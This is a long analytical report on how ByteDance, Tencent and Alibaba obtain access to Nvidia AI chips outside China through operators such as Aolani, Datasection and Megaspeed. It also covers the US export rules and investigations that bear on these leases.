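The Journal reported that ByteDance plans to use the computing power for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from its customers worldwide. Engadget attributes the research purpose to ByteDance itself ("the company says"), but ByteDance had not responded to Reuters, and the other summaries attribute both purposes to the Journal. Both purposes probably reflect what people close to the deal understood ByteDance to want.

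ByteDance does have demand outside China. It earns about a quarter of its revenue there and offers more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola, the video creator Dreamina and the homework helper Gauth, with parallel versions for other markets. In January the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz counted five ByteDance products among the world's 50 most popular AI consumer apps. Generating video takes far more computing than answering a text question, so Dreamina and the Seedance video model alone could use many accelerators.

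The research purpose is less clear. The Decoder lists sizable ByteDance AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. These are the obvious users, but no report links the Malaysian chips to any of them. "Outside China" might describe where the researchers work or only where the chips are. Engineers in Beijing could also use the cluster, and the Financial Times had already reported that ByteDance was training models in Southeast Asia. The researchers' location would matter for judging whether the cluster serves ByteDance's foreign business or its Chinese one, but it doesn't affect the headquarters test.

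ByteDance also had trouble using Nvidia chips at home because of Chinese as well as American restrictions. It bought more of them than any other Chinese company in 2025, but Chinese regulators then stopped it from putting them in new data centers, according to two employees cited in Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. This gives ByteDance a reason to use chips abroad even when it can legally import them. Chief executive Liang Rubo told staff in January that the company's goal was "to reach the very top in AI", according to DigitalToday.

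ByteDance was looking for foreign capacity well before the Aolani plan. Before Blackwell chips reached the market, its co-founder Zhang Yiming was negotiating with data centers across Southeast Asia for access to the chips. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans to invest billions in Nvidia AI chips* summarizes a report by The Information that the company planned to invest up to $7 billion in Nvidia chips outside mainland China the following year. If the two plans overlap at all, the Malaysian cluster would account for a little over a third of that sum.

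### What has happened since March

On 21 September, after the Journal's report, Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia under which it expects to install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. A week later its partner YCO Cloud (2026) announced that the Philippine site would open in the first quarter with more than 10,000 of these chips. In October Aolani signed letters of intent, which usually commit neither side to very much, for up to another 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, with operations to begin in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

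Aolani did not mention ByteDance or the 36,000-chip plan in these announcements, but its totals can be used to check the plan's progress roughly. Subtracting the 22,000 new chips from the 48,000 total leaves about 26,000 that Aolani had already installed or was counting on. Hardware worth $100 million could not have included nearly that many, so Aolani must have bought or ordered far more after March. But 26,000 is still fewer than 36,000, so if Aolani's total was complete, the full cluster was not in place in September.

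The totals leave room for the plan to go ahead in stages. If about 10,000 of its chips are in the Philippines, Aolani would have about 38,000 in Malaysia in early 2027, enough for the planned 36,000 and a couple of thousand H100s. The power figures also fit the plan. At about 120 kilowatts each, 500 GB200 racks would need about 60 megawatts before cooling, and Xinhua puts Aolani's 2026 commitments in Malaysia at about 80 megawatts. These numbers suggest the plan may be going ahead, but they would be the same if Aolani had found other customers for much of the space. It remains unclear whether ByteDance is using any Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

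In its September announcement, Aolani also said that its collaboration with Nvidia includes "a revenue-sharing and credit-support model", which helps explain how a small operator can finance such growth. The terms are not public, but the phrase suggests that Nvidia takes a share of what Aolani earns and helps it borrow. Nvidia would then have a financial stake in the rentals as well as the chip sales.

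Two months later, American policy and Nvidia's own limits had made the original plan much harder to carry out. BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 330 B200s, or fewer than five racks. The cluster planned for ByteDance is more than 100 times over that threshold, so Aolani would need a license to provide it. Aolani would also need a license to bring new chips into Malaysia, whoever used them, because the exemption for that country covers only American companies. Chips already on their way on 19 November are still allowed to arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, but Aolani expected its next large delivery after that date. The Philippines is not among the five countries with the special license requirement, but a large rental to ByteDance there would still need permission.

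Whether Aolani needs a license to continue its existing lease of H100 servers to ByteDance depends on the number of servers, which is unpublished. Aolani can keep renting out up to about 760 H100 chips, or some 95 servers of eight chips each, without a license, provided ByteDance uses nothing else there or in connected data centers. Above that, AIAIAI.FYI gives 17 February 2027 as the deadline for obtaining a license or cutting off access.

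Nvidia's reported 49% cap on Chinese business would also constrain the plan. If Aolani rented 36,000 of its 48,000 accelerators to ByteDance, the Chinese share would be 75%. To stay under the cap, Aolani would need more than 73,000 accelerators and would have to rent the additional ones to customers outside China. The 500 megawatts of capacity it signed up for in October might be enough for several times that many, if it can still get the chips.

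Malaysia's own rules have so far concerned hardware. In July 2025 it introduced a permit requirement meant to stop companies from re-exporting American high-performance chips, after suspicions that smugglers were sending them through Malaysia to China. That issue doesn't arise when the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses them over a network. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026, days before BIS published its rule, the government announced that it was considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of advanced chips inside them. Such a law could give Malaysian officials information about ByteDance's rentals that they don't appear to have now.

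### The talks in Indonesia

ByteDance was also discussing the use of more than 7,000 B200s at a data center in Indonesia, the Journal reported. If these also come in racks of 72, that is about a hundred racks, a fifth as many as in the Malaysian plan. The Decoder, DigitalToday and Tom's Hardware, in their accounts of the Journal's report, name no operator, site or delivery date, and all describe the plan as under discussion or consideration. No payment has been reported. The Indonesian cluster is therefore much less certain than the Malaysian one, and it would face the same American license requirement.

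A similar number has since appeared in a different Indonesian deal, and the two are easy to confuse. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Tencent will get access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, as part of roughly $3 billion in leasing deals between Nscale and Chinese customers. ByteDance is also one of those customers, but the 6,000 chips are for Tencent.

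### Data centers in Johor with unknown contents

ByteDance has occupied data centers in Malaysia for years, most visibly in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. DCD's *TikTok owner ByteDance to expand Malaysia data center footprint* reports that ByteDance is the anchor tenant of a 110-megawatt campus that Bridge Data Centres opened there in 2022. Bridge's own account of the opening ceremony, which a ByteDance policy director attended, also names ByteDance as anchor tenant. Malaysia's trade minister later announced that ByteDance intended to invest another 1.5 billion ringgit ($317 million) in data centers. He also mentioned a proposed 10 billion ringgit to make the country a regional AI hub, according to Mingtiandi's *ByteDance eyes $2.4B investment in Malaysia data centres, AI hub*. ByteDance gave no details of the expansion.

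None of these accounts mentions accelerators. A campus from 2022 could be full of ordinary servers that store and deliver TikTok videos, and a figure of 110 megawatts is little evidence of which machines use the electricity. ByteDance could have bought advanced Nvidia chips for the site before the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. Since then it has needed a license to bring in its own chips. An operator like Aolani could still have placed its racks in such a building and rented them to ByteDance, which is one reason a list of ByteDance's landlords is a poor guide to its computing power.

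Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that ByteDance is the largest customer of DayOne, a Singapore data center company. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one DayOne campus, Nusajaya in Johor, holds AI chips equivalent to about 584,000 H100s. That is about seven times the computing power of the 36,000 B200s planned with Aolani. ByteDance's position as DayOne's largest customer does not establish that it uses a large part of Nusajaya.

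The evidence doesn't support that. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the owner of the chips as unknown and does not name ByteDance as a user. It estimated the number of chips from satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment on the buildings, and DayOne's disclosures, so the total is uncertain too. DayOne also has other large tenants, including Oracle, which was to be the only one at DayOne's plots on the Indonesian island of Batam. ByteDance might use a large share of Nusajaya or none of it. If it uses even a seventh of Nusajaya, the ByteDance cluster that has drawn the most attention would be only half of what the company has or wants in Malaysia.

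The table gives the date of each source, except for the Bridge campus, where it gives the year of opening.

| Site | Operator | Chip | Number | Status | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, exact site not public | Aolani | H100 | Not public | Installed; leased since February 2025, according to press reports | Wall Street Journal, via The Decoder | March 2026 |
| Malaysia, exact site not public | Aolani | B200 (B300 in some reports) | About 36,000 | Planned; initial payments reported; installation unconfirmed | Wall Street Journal, via Tom's Hardware | March 2026 |
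| Indonesia, exact site not public | Not public | B200 | More than 7,000 | In talks | Wall Street Journal, via DigitalToday | March 2026 |
| Sedenak Tech Park, Johor | Bridge Data Centres | Not public | Not public (110 MW campus) | Tenancy confirmed by the operator; AI chips unconfirmed | Bridge Data Centres; DCD | 2022 |
| DayOne sites, not specified | DayOne | Not public | Not public | ByteDance reported as largest customer; AI chips unconfirmed | Bloomberg | July 2025 |

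## Alibaba in Southeast Asia and Tencent in Japan and Australia

Two people told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the article's text in The Irish Times. They said such training had increased steadily since April, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese firms.

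Losing the H20 probably explains only part of the increase. The chip does about a seventh as many operations per second as an H100 and suits inference better than training, so it was a poor substitute for the chips abroad. But the April curb showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut off even a chip designed to satisfy its rules. In May, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted these leases. The two sources mentioned only the H20, but a company planning to train abroad for years would also have wanted to know that its lease would stay legal.

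The newspaper named DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for capable and cheap models, as an exception. DeepSeek was training in China on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had built up before the US bans took effect. Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help develop Chinese chips for training models. So a Chinese company could still train strong models at home in 2025, at least if it had bought enough Nvidia hardware in time. Alibaba has a harder choice about how to use its older chips, because it also has to supply its cloud customers.

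### What is missing about Alibaba

Nobody has published a site, an operator, a chip model or a number of chips for Alibaba's training in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported that many data centers in Singapore and Malaysia had high-end Nvidia chips, but it was describing the region, not the data centers Alibaba used. The article doesn't make clear whether both sources knew about both companies. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper.

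A later story, republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, adds a little more support. It cites people familiar with the operations as saying that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were all training models outside China. The story could be independent confirmation or just a repeat of the Financial Times's reporting.

Alibaba also has its own data centers in the region, including in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, but they are a poor guide to how many advanced chips it can use there. Because of the headquarters test, any newer Nvidia chips that Alibaba uses in Southeast Asia are more likely to belong to another company. An announcement of another Alibaba data center in Malaysia would therefore be weak evidence that it has more Blackwells.

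Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but these files don't contain a record of which data center the company trained them in either.

Chinese demand for foreign capacity was still strong a year after the Financial Times report. 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*, cites a Reuters report of 12 November 2026 that leading Chinese cloud providers and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia computing power abroad before the new US rule arrived. 황 doesn't name the companies, but Alibaba fits the description. It is reasonable to believe that Alibaba trained Qwen models on leased Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia in 2025, though any figure for the number of chips would be a guess.

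### How a marketing firm came to rent out Blackwells

Tencent's case is much better documented, because Datasection, the operator that reportedly serves it, is a publicly traded company. Datasection was founded in Tokyo in 2000, was known for data analysis and marketing services, and had 221 employees in mid-2025. Its June 2025 business plan listed First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singapore holding company, first among its shareholders, followed by Japanese companies such as the telecommunications group KDDI and the insurer Nippon Life. Datasection's ownership matters, as Aolani's does, because of the headquarters test.

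Datasection's first attempt to build an AI data center failed. In June 2024 it agreed with KDDI, the electronics maker Sharp and the American server company Supermicro to discuss building one at a former Sharp factory in Sakai, near Osaka. It announced the end of those talks in December 2024.

The order for 5,000 B200s followed seven months later. MEXC gives the price as $272 million. Six days after the order, Datasection announced a service contract under which the customer would pay about $135 million a year for three years, and which Datasection could extend by another two. At those prices the rent would cover the servers in about two years, not counting electricity, the building and interest. A small company with no history in the business could borrow against a contract like that.

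On 3 October 2025 Datasection announced a larger contract, for 10,000 B200s in 1,250 servers at a planned data center in Sydney, and said the customer was the same as in the first project. In December it changed the order to the newer B300, which it would buy from the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. It then signed a new version of the Sydney contract, which raised the annual fee from $266 million to $297 million, or $891 million over three years, and the customer agreed to pay another $74 million for setup, according to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025).

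The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer. According to these notices, the first contract was worth $406 million over three years and the original Sydney contract $800 million, for a total of $1.206 billion. The newspaper's figure is therefore what the customer had agreed to pay over three years, not what it had already paid. The revised Sydney terms brought the total to nearly $1.4 billion.

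### The company in between

Both contracts run through an intermediary, NowNaw Japan, so Datasection has no direct contract with this customer. NowNaw is a Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with capital of ¥10 million (about $64,000), and one person owned 90% of it in September 2025. It also develops TAIZA, the software Datasection uses to manage large clusters, and does part of the operating work. In the year to March 2026, NowNaw accounted for ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion in revenue, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

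This arrangement makes the money harder to follow, though it may have an ordinary reason, such as NowNaw having found the customer. Datasection's accounts show payments from NowNaw, a small Tokyo firm whose finances Datasection withholds because of a confidentiality agreement. An official who asked Datasection only for the name of its direct customer would not learn who used the chips.

### Is the customer Tencent?

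Barron's and the Financial Times both named Tencent in December 2025. Barron's cited a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to a summary on the investor site Stocktwits. The Financial Times cited "people familiar with the matter" and reported that the relationship went through a third party, which matches the filings. The two newspapers may have spoken to the same person.

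Norihiko Ishihara, Datasection's chief executive, would neither confirm nor deny to Barron's that the customer was Tencent. MEXC reports that elsewhere he spoke only of a "major customer". Datasection wrote in December that it was keeping the name secret at the customer's request.

Tencent is probably Datasection's customer, since two newspapers named it and one explained how its source knew. Datasection describes the customer as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", which fits Tencent but also Alibaba and a few American companies. An American company would have less reason to hide the deal, although many ordinary contracts are confidential.

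### What became of the 15,000 chips

When newspapers wrote about the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent is usually said to have access to, few of them were in Datasection's data centers. The first site had changed completely by the following spring.

Benzinga, citing the Financial Times, placed the chips in a data center near Osaka. But Datasection had moved the project to Inzai, a city near Tokyo, because the customer wanted lower latency. The customer also asked for B300s instead of B200s, so in May 2026 Datasection agreed to buy 635 servers with 5,080 B300s from the Taiwanese manufacturer Compal for $325 million, according to its *固定資産（NVIDIA 製 B300 を搭載した GPU サーバー）の取得に関するお知らせ* (2026). Datasection had originally ordered 625 B200 servers. It planned to use the 48 it had received, which contained 384 chips, in another project and was still negotiating with the supplier over the other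 577.

The reason for the move suggests that the customer may want Inzai at least partly for inference, perhaps for users in or near Tokyo. A delay of a few thousandths of a second between the data center and the outside world makes little difference to a training run, in which the chips mostly exchange data with each other, but it matters more when a model is answering people's requests. This is only a hint, because engineers working on the cluster interactively would also notice a shorter delay.

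Datasection planned to fund ¥13.6 billion of the hardware purchase, a little over a quarter, with an advance payment from the customer, ¥30.6 billion with loans, and the rest with new shares. The change of chip had reopened the terms of the service contract, including the size of the advance payment, so in May the price of the first project was no longer settled.

Neither site was running at full scale by August. On 17 July Datasection (2026) announced that the first B300 servers had begun to arrive in Inzai, where construction was largely complete. The Sydney site, at a data center called SYD1 near the city's business district, had been due to start in March and then in July. Late equipment deliveries had already delayed it. Datasection's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Quarter* (2026), dated 14 August, reported further delays in Japan, Australia and Thailand but gave no new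 dates.

According to the same accounts, Datasection's property and equipment, including projects under construction, came to ¥7.2 billion (about $45 million) on 30 June. The 5,080 B300s for Inzai alone were to cost $325 million. Unless another company was holding the hardware for it, Datasection can have had only a small fraction of the 15,000 chips at that point.

This makes it hard to believe w.media's report that Datasection's software was operating 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand on 18 May 2026. The figure is very close to the number planned for the three sites together, so it probably describes intended capacity. In any case, the Thai site is not evidence about Tencent, because Datasection plans to put 4,696 B200s there for a customer based in the United States, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*.

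### The chips that the customer did use

Datasection's sudden revenue came from extra capacity that the customer had requested early. Datasection supplied it from September 2025 with another company's servers, so the revenue didn't depend on its own sites running. According to w.media, this capacity brought in about ¥320 million in the first month and about ¥4.5 billion a month from October.

At the price in the July 2025 contract, ¥4.5 billion (roughly $29 million) would rent about 13,000 B200s. The real number could be quite different, because neither the type of chip nor the price per chip is public. The stopgap order had become the largest part of Datasection's business. For the year beginning in April 2026, the company had expected ¥79.9 billion from it (around $500 million), more than the annual fees for Osaka and Sydney combined.

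In August, Datasection disclosed that the contract had terminated "in light of various circumstances", effective 1 April 2026. Datasection instead received a single fee of $35 million for structuring the project and for the referral.

The customer may have kept using the chips after the contract ended. A referral fee is paid for bringing two other companies together, so the customer could have continued renting from the owner of the servers without Datasection as the intermediary. This fits the facts but is unconfirmed. American policy is another possible explanation, but the tighter guidance on Chinese subsidiaries that BIS issued in May concerned purchases and appeared two months after the termination took effect.

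The best evidence that Tencent has actually used chips through Datasection concerns machines whose owner, location and model are unpublished. Most of the 15,000 Blackwell chips were still on order.

### The Oracle lease

In October 2026 Tencent appeared to have secured a much larger deal, a five-year, $7 billion lease of about 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported the terms, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). The deal fell through a month later. Two people familiar with the plan said it ended after US officials raised concerns, according to *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (EconoTimes, 2026).

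Press reports disagreed about whether the deal had been signed. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) described a signed agreement, while EconoTimes described a proposal for "as many as" 100,000 chips. Either way, the 100,000 chips should not be counted among those Tencent has.

The chips in Tencent's deal with Oracle may not have been Blackwells. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, noted that neither company said which chips Tencent would rent and estimated that the hourly price was 43% below the usual rate for an H100. Seven billion dollars for 100,000 chips over five years comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, while Datasection's customer had agreed to pay about $3.10 for a B200 and $3.40 for a B300. A very large order earns a discount, but a price this low also fits older or weaker chips.

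The US government stopped Oracle's deal with Tencent, or helped to stop it, about two weeks before a US rule restricted such rentals. As an American company, Oracle would have found it hard to ignore officials in Washington. Chinese authorities had also pressed Tencent to give priority to domestic chips, according to Radar Digital's *Oracle cancels US$ 7 billion deal with Tencent under US pressure* (2026). Tencent's other reported deal in Southeast Asia, for 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British operator Nscale, is far smaller.

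### What the new rule means for Inzai and Sydney

The November 2026 rule applies to both of Datasection's projects if the customer is Tencent. The 5,080 chips in Inzai total at least 15 times the threshold of 12 million TPP, and the 10,000 in Sydney total about 30 times the threshold. Datasection can still bring the chips into Japan and Australia, which are not among the five countries with the special import requirement, but it would need a license to rent this many of them to Tencent. The 90 days that BIS allows existing services would help only if a site had begun serving the customer before 19 November.

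Nvidia's reported 49% cap on Chinese business is a separate problem, because Tencent would have about 76% of the chips planned for Inzai, Sydney and Thailand. To meet the cap, Datasection would have to find other customers for about a third of Tencent's chips or add about 11,000 chips for customers outside China.

The rating agency Fitch expects operators that depend on Chinese customers to suffer most from the rule. It thinks they could resell their capacity to others at a discount, offer slower services, or keep running their current Nvidia chips without getting newer ones. It also expects delays at projects close to completion, because operators usually buy the chips and settle the last details with customers late in construction. Datasection's first two sites were at about that stage in August. At the time, the company still thought new orders would make up for its lost revenue, and it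 left its annual forecast unchanged.

### Comparing the evidence

The evidence has a different weakness for each company. Aolani has acknowledged ByteDance as a customer, but the reported size of the cluster in Malaysia comes from unnamed people. In Tencent's case, Datasection has disclosed the chips, prices and dates but not the customer's name. In Alibaba's case, only unnamed people have said that the training took place.

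The 100,000 chips at Oracle would have been worth far more to Tencent than anything at Inzai, but the evidence for them is anonymous accounts of an arrangement that no longer exists. Datasection's filings are more reliable, partly because they record many delays and changes of plan that a single newspaper story could not have shown. Alibaba's record might show similar delays and changes if its landlords were listed companies.

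The table treats Tencent as Datasection's customer, as the press has reported.

| Site | Operator | Chip | Number | Status | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba: Southeast Asia, exact sites not public | Not public; typically non-Chinese | Nvidia, model not public | Not public | Reported in use for training | Financial Times, via The Irish Times | November 2025 |
| Tencent: Osaka | Datasection | B200 | 5,000 | Site abandoned; 384 chips delivered, for another project | Datasection | May 2026 |
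| Tencent: Inzai, near Tokyo | Datasection | B300 | 5,080 | Contracted; deliveries began in July; full operation delayed | Datasection | August 2026 |
| Tencent: Sydney | Datasection | B300 | 10,000 | Contracted; full operation delayed | Datasection | August 2026 |
| Tencent: overseas, exact site not public | Another company, through Datasection | Not public | Not public | In use from September 2025; Datasection's contract ended as of 1 April 2026 | Datasection | August 2026 |
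| Tencent: Southeast Asia | Oracle | Not public | Up to 100,000 | Canceled | EconoTimes | November 2026 |
| Tencent: Indonesia | Nscale | GB300 | 6,000 | Planned, according to press reports | Financial Times, via AIAIAI.FYI | 2026 |

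## Singapore intermediaries, the Middle East and the United States

On 1 December 2026, Reuters reported new details of Alibaba's leases in Southeast Asia from internal records of Megaspeed, a cloud operator in Singapore. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Apex is also in Singapore, but the chips were meant for data centers in other countries.

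### Companies in Singapore, chips elsewhere

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $23.7 billion two years later. Nvidia assigns this revenue by where it bills the customer, so a server that it bills to a Singapore company and ships to Malaysia counts as a Singapore sale. Singapore has good banks and reliable courts but little spare land or electricity, so it is a better place to sign a contract for a large cluster than to build one. Aolani, which leases servers to ByteDance in Malaysia, and Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary that rents chips in Norway, both have their headquarters in Singapore.

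A Singapore address also doesn't determine a company's nationality under US rules. Apex was set up in July 2023 and shares a building with Alibaba's shopping business Lazada. It belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is also a Cayman company, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou, so Apex counts as Chinese under the headquarters test. Megaspeed would have needed a US license to sell Apex a Blackwell chip, but before November 2026 it generally didn't need a license to rent Apex access to one.

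Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie about where goods are going. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud in buying servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry also said that the servers in the Megaspeed investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering Singapore's market.

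### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed started in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips, more than half of it Blackwell. Crypto News Navigator, which appears to be summarizing an earlier Bloomberg investigation, attributes these numbers to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. That would mean roughly 50,000 Blackwell chips or more, whether "half" refers to the number of chips or to their dollar value.

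The internal records cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 3,450 servers with H100s, about 3,070 with H200s and 249 "computing modules" with the newer GB300 chip. The modules cost about $3.2 million each, so they are almost certainly racks of 72 chips. With eight chips in each of the other servers, the orders total about 70,000 chips. The customs total is nearly twice that, so Megaspeed must have placed other orders too.

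Aivres, a California company, supplied these machines and was also to provide the racks for ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. It has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. If Nvidia keeps to that, the ByteDance cluster, whose legal position is no longer straightforward, has also lost its reported supplier.

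### What Alibaba's subsidiary ordered

The table lists the main entries that Reuters connected with Alibaba. The last column is an estimate from prices and from Nvidia's specifications.

| Entry | Value | Hardware in the record | Probable chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly services, late 2024 | $14–16 million each | Not public | About 10,000 H100s, at $2 per chip per hour |
| Computing agreement | $445 million | 2,248 modules | About 18,000 H200s |
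| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $2.12 billion | 615 modules | About 44,000 Blackwells |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | $1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | About 32,000 Blackwells |
| Project in Indonesia | About $340 million | 625 systems | 5,000, if these are eight-chip servers |
| Supplementary agreement | $1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops | About 17,900 GB300s |

Two of these entries match purchases from Aivres. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, matching the number of modules in the $445 million agreement. It also ordered 249 GB300 racks, each of which Nvidia rates at 180 petaflops on 16-bit numbers (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Together the racks would supply 44,820 petaflops, the amount in the supplementary agreement. Megaspeed seems to have bought these machines for Alibaba's use.

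Speedmatrix placed the GB300 order in July 2025, the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Filling the order would have required getting around that listing or using chips that Aivres already held. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, so the order may not have been filled.

The amounts in the last column can't be reliably added up, because Reuters warns that they include overlapping transactions. Both March deposits, for example, amend the same agreement, which runs to March 2028, and the second could replace part of the first. The monthly services from late 2024 are the best sign that Alibaba was already using Megaspeed's chips, since a company has little reason to approve a monthly bill for machines that aren't running. But these entries are only approvals, and the records don't identify the end users or show whether anyone in China had remote access,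 so they can't confirm that Alibaba trained Qwen on Megaspeed's hardware.

### Who paid for the chips

The two deposits come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the full price of a rack. Prepayment is normal in this business, and Datasection expected its customer to advance about a quarter of the hardware cost at Inzai. Alibaba, however, seems to have financed nearly the full cost of the systems. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power in Southeast Asia.

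Apex also had some protection if the arrangement failed. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged equipment and other assets to Apex as security for its obligations, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to corporate records cited in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Aolani, by contrast, says its customers have no claim over its chips. Culper Research, an American firm, alleged in May that Alibaba may have channeled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's purchases. Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it stood to profit if investors believed the allegation, but the deposits Reuters later found are consistent with it.

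The financing matters legally because, as The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* explained, remote service to customers in China was not necessarily illegal, but could be if an operator acted on behalf of a Chinese company. An operator that buys chips at its own risk and rents them to any customer is in a fairly strong position. Megaspeed's position looks weaker if Alibaba chose the machines, paid for them in advance and could claim them on default. However, a company can finance equipment and have a claim on it without being the operator. The contracts would have to show who controlled the hardware and who would have lost money if it had stood idle.

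### What investigators allege and what they have found

The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips on to China. Crypto News Navigator reports that customs records suggest the company imported more hardware than observers could find in operation. A letter from Senator Cotton's office to the Commerce Secretary cites a report that US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Those chips may have been bound for China, or they may have been waiting for construction to finish, since data center projects often run late.

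US officials have confirmed an investigation but not announced a finding of diversion. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation, and its statement refers to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

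On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). BIS can list companies for this risk without proving that any chips were diverted. In practice the seven companies can no longer get American chips, because BIS will probably refuse any license. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

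Singapore's police began investigating in February 2025 whether companies had falsely declared where servers were going. A year later, they found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed at the time, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. They warned her and barred her from the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. These findings don't settle whether anyone broke American export law, which Singapore doesn't enforce.

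Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports the company's statement that she left in August 2025. Nvidia has long said it has seen no evidence of smuggling.

On 28 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. The report is evidence that Blackwells reached China and makes the suspicion about Megaspeed more plausible. But Huang's link to the data center doesn't establish that the chips came from Megaspeed, let alone that Megaspeed had bought them for Alibaba.

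### Cloud regions in the Gulf

Alibaba has sold cloud services from Dubai since 2016. Since 2022 it has also sold them from Riyadh, through a joint venture with the Saudi telecommunications company stc. In February 2025 Tencent announced a $150 million investment that included its first Saudi data centers. These are ordinary cloud regions, groups of data centers where local businesses run websites, databases and applications. They may contain some accelerators, but even if Tencent spent the whole $150 million on chips, it could buy only about 2,300 B300s at the price Datasection agreed to pay.

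US rules also made it harder to arrange a large rental in the Gulf than in Malaysia. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, whoever the buyer is. BIS could therefore set conditions on new clusters in the Gulf, while operators in Malaysia were buying chips without a license.

The US government has attached conditions to its chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The plan reserved the campus's computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers, and called for identity checks on customers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, a Saudi state company. It allowed each company the equivalent of up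 to 35,000 GB300s and required strict security and reporting from both. G42 had already sold its Chinese investments, including shares in ByteDance.

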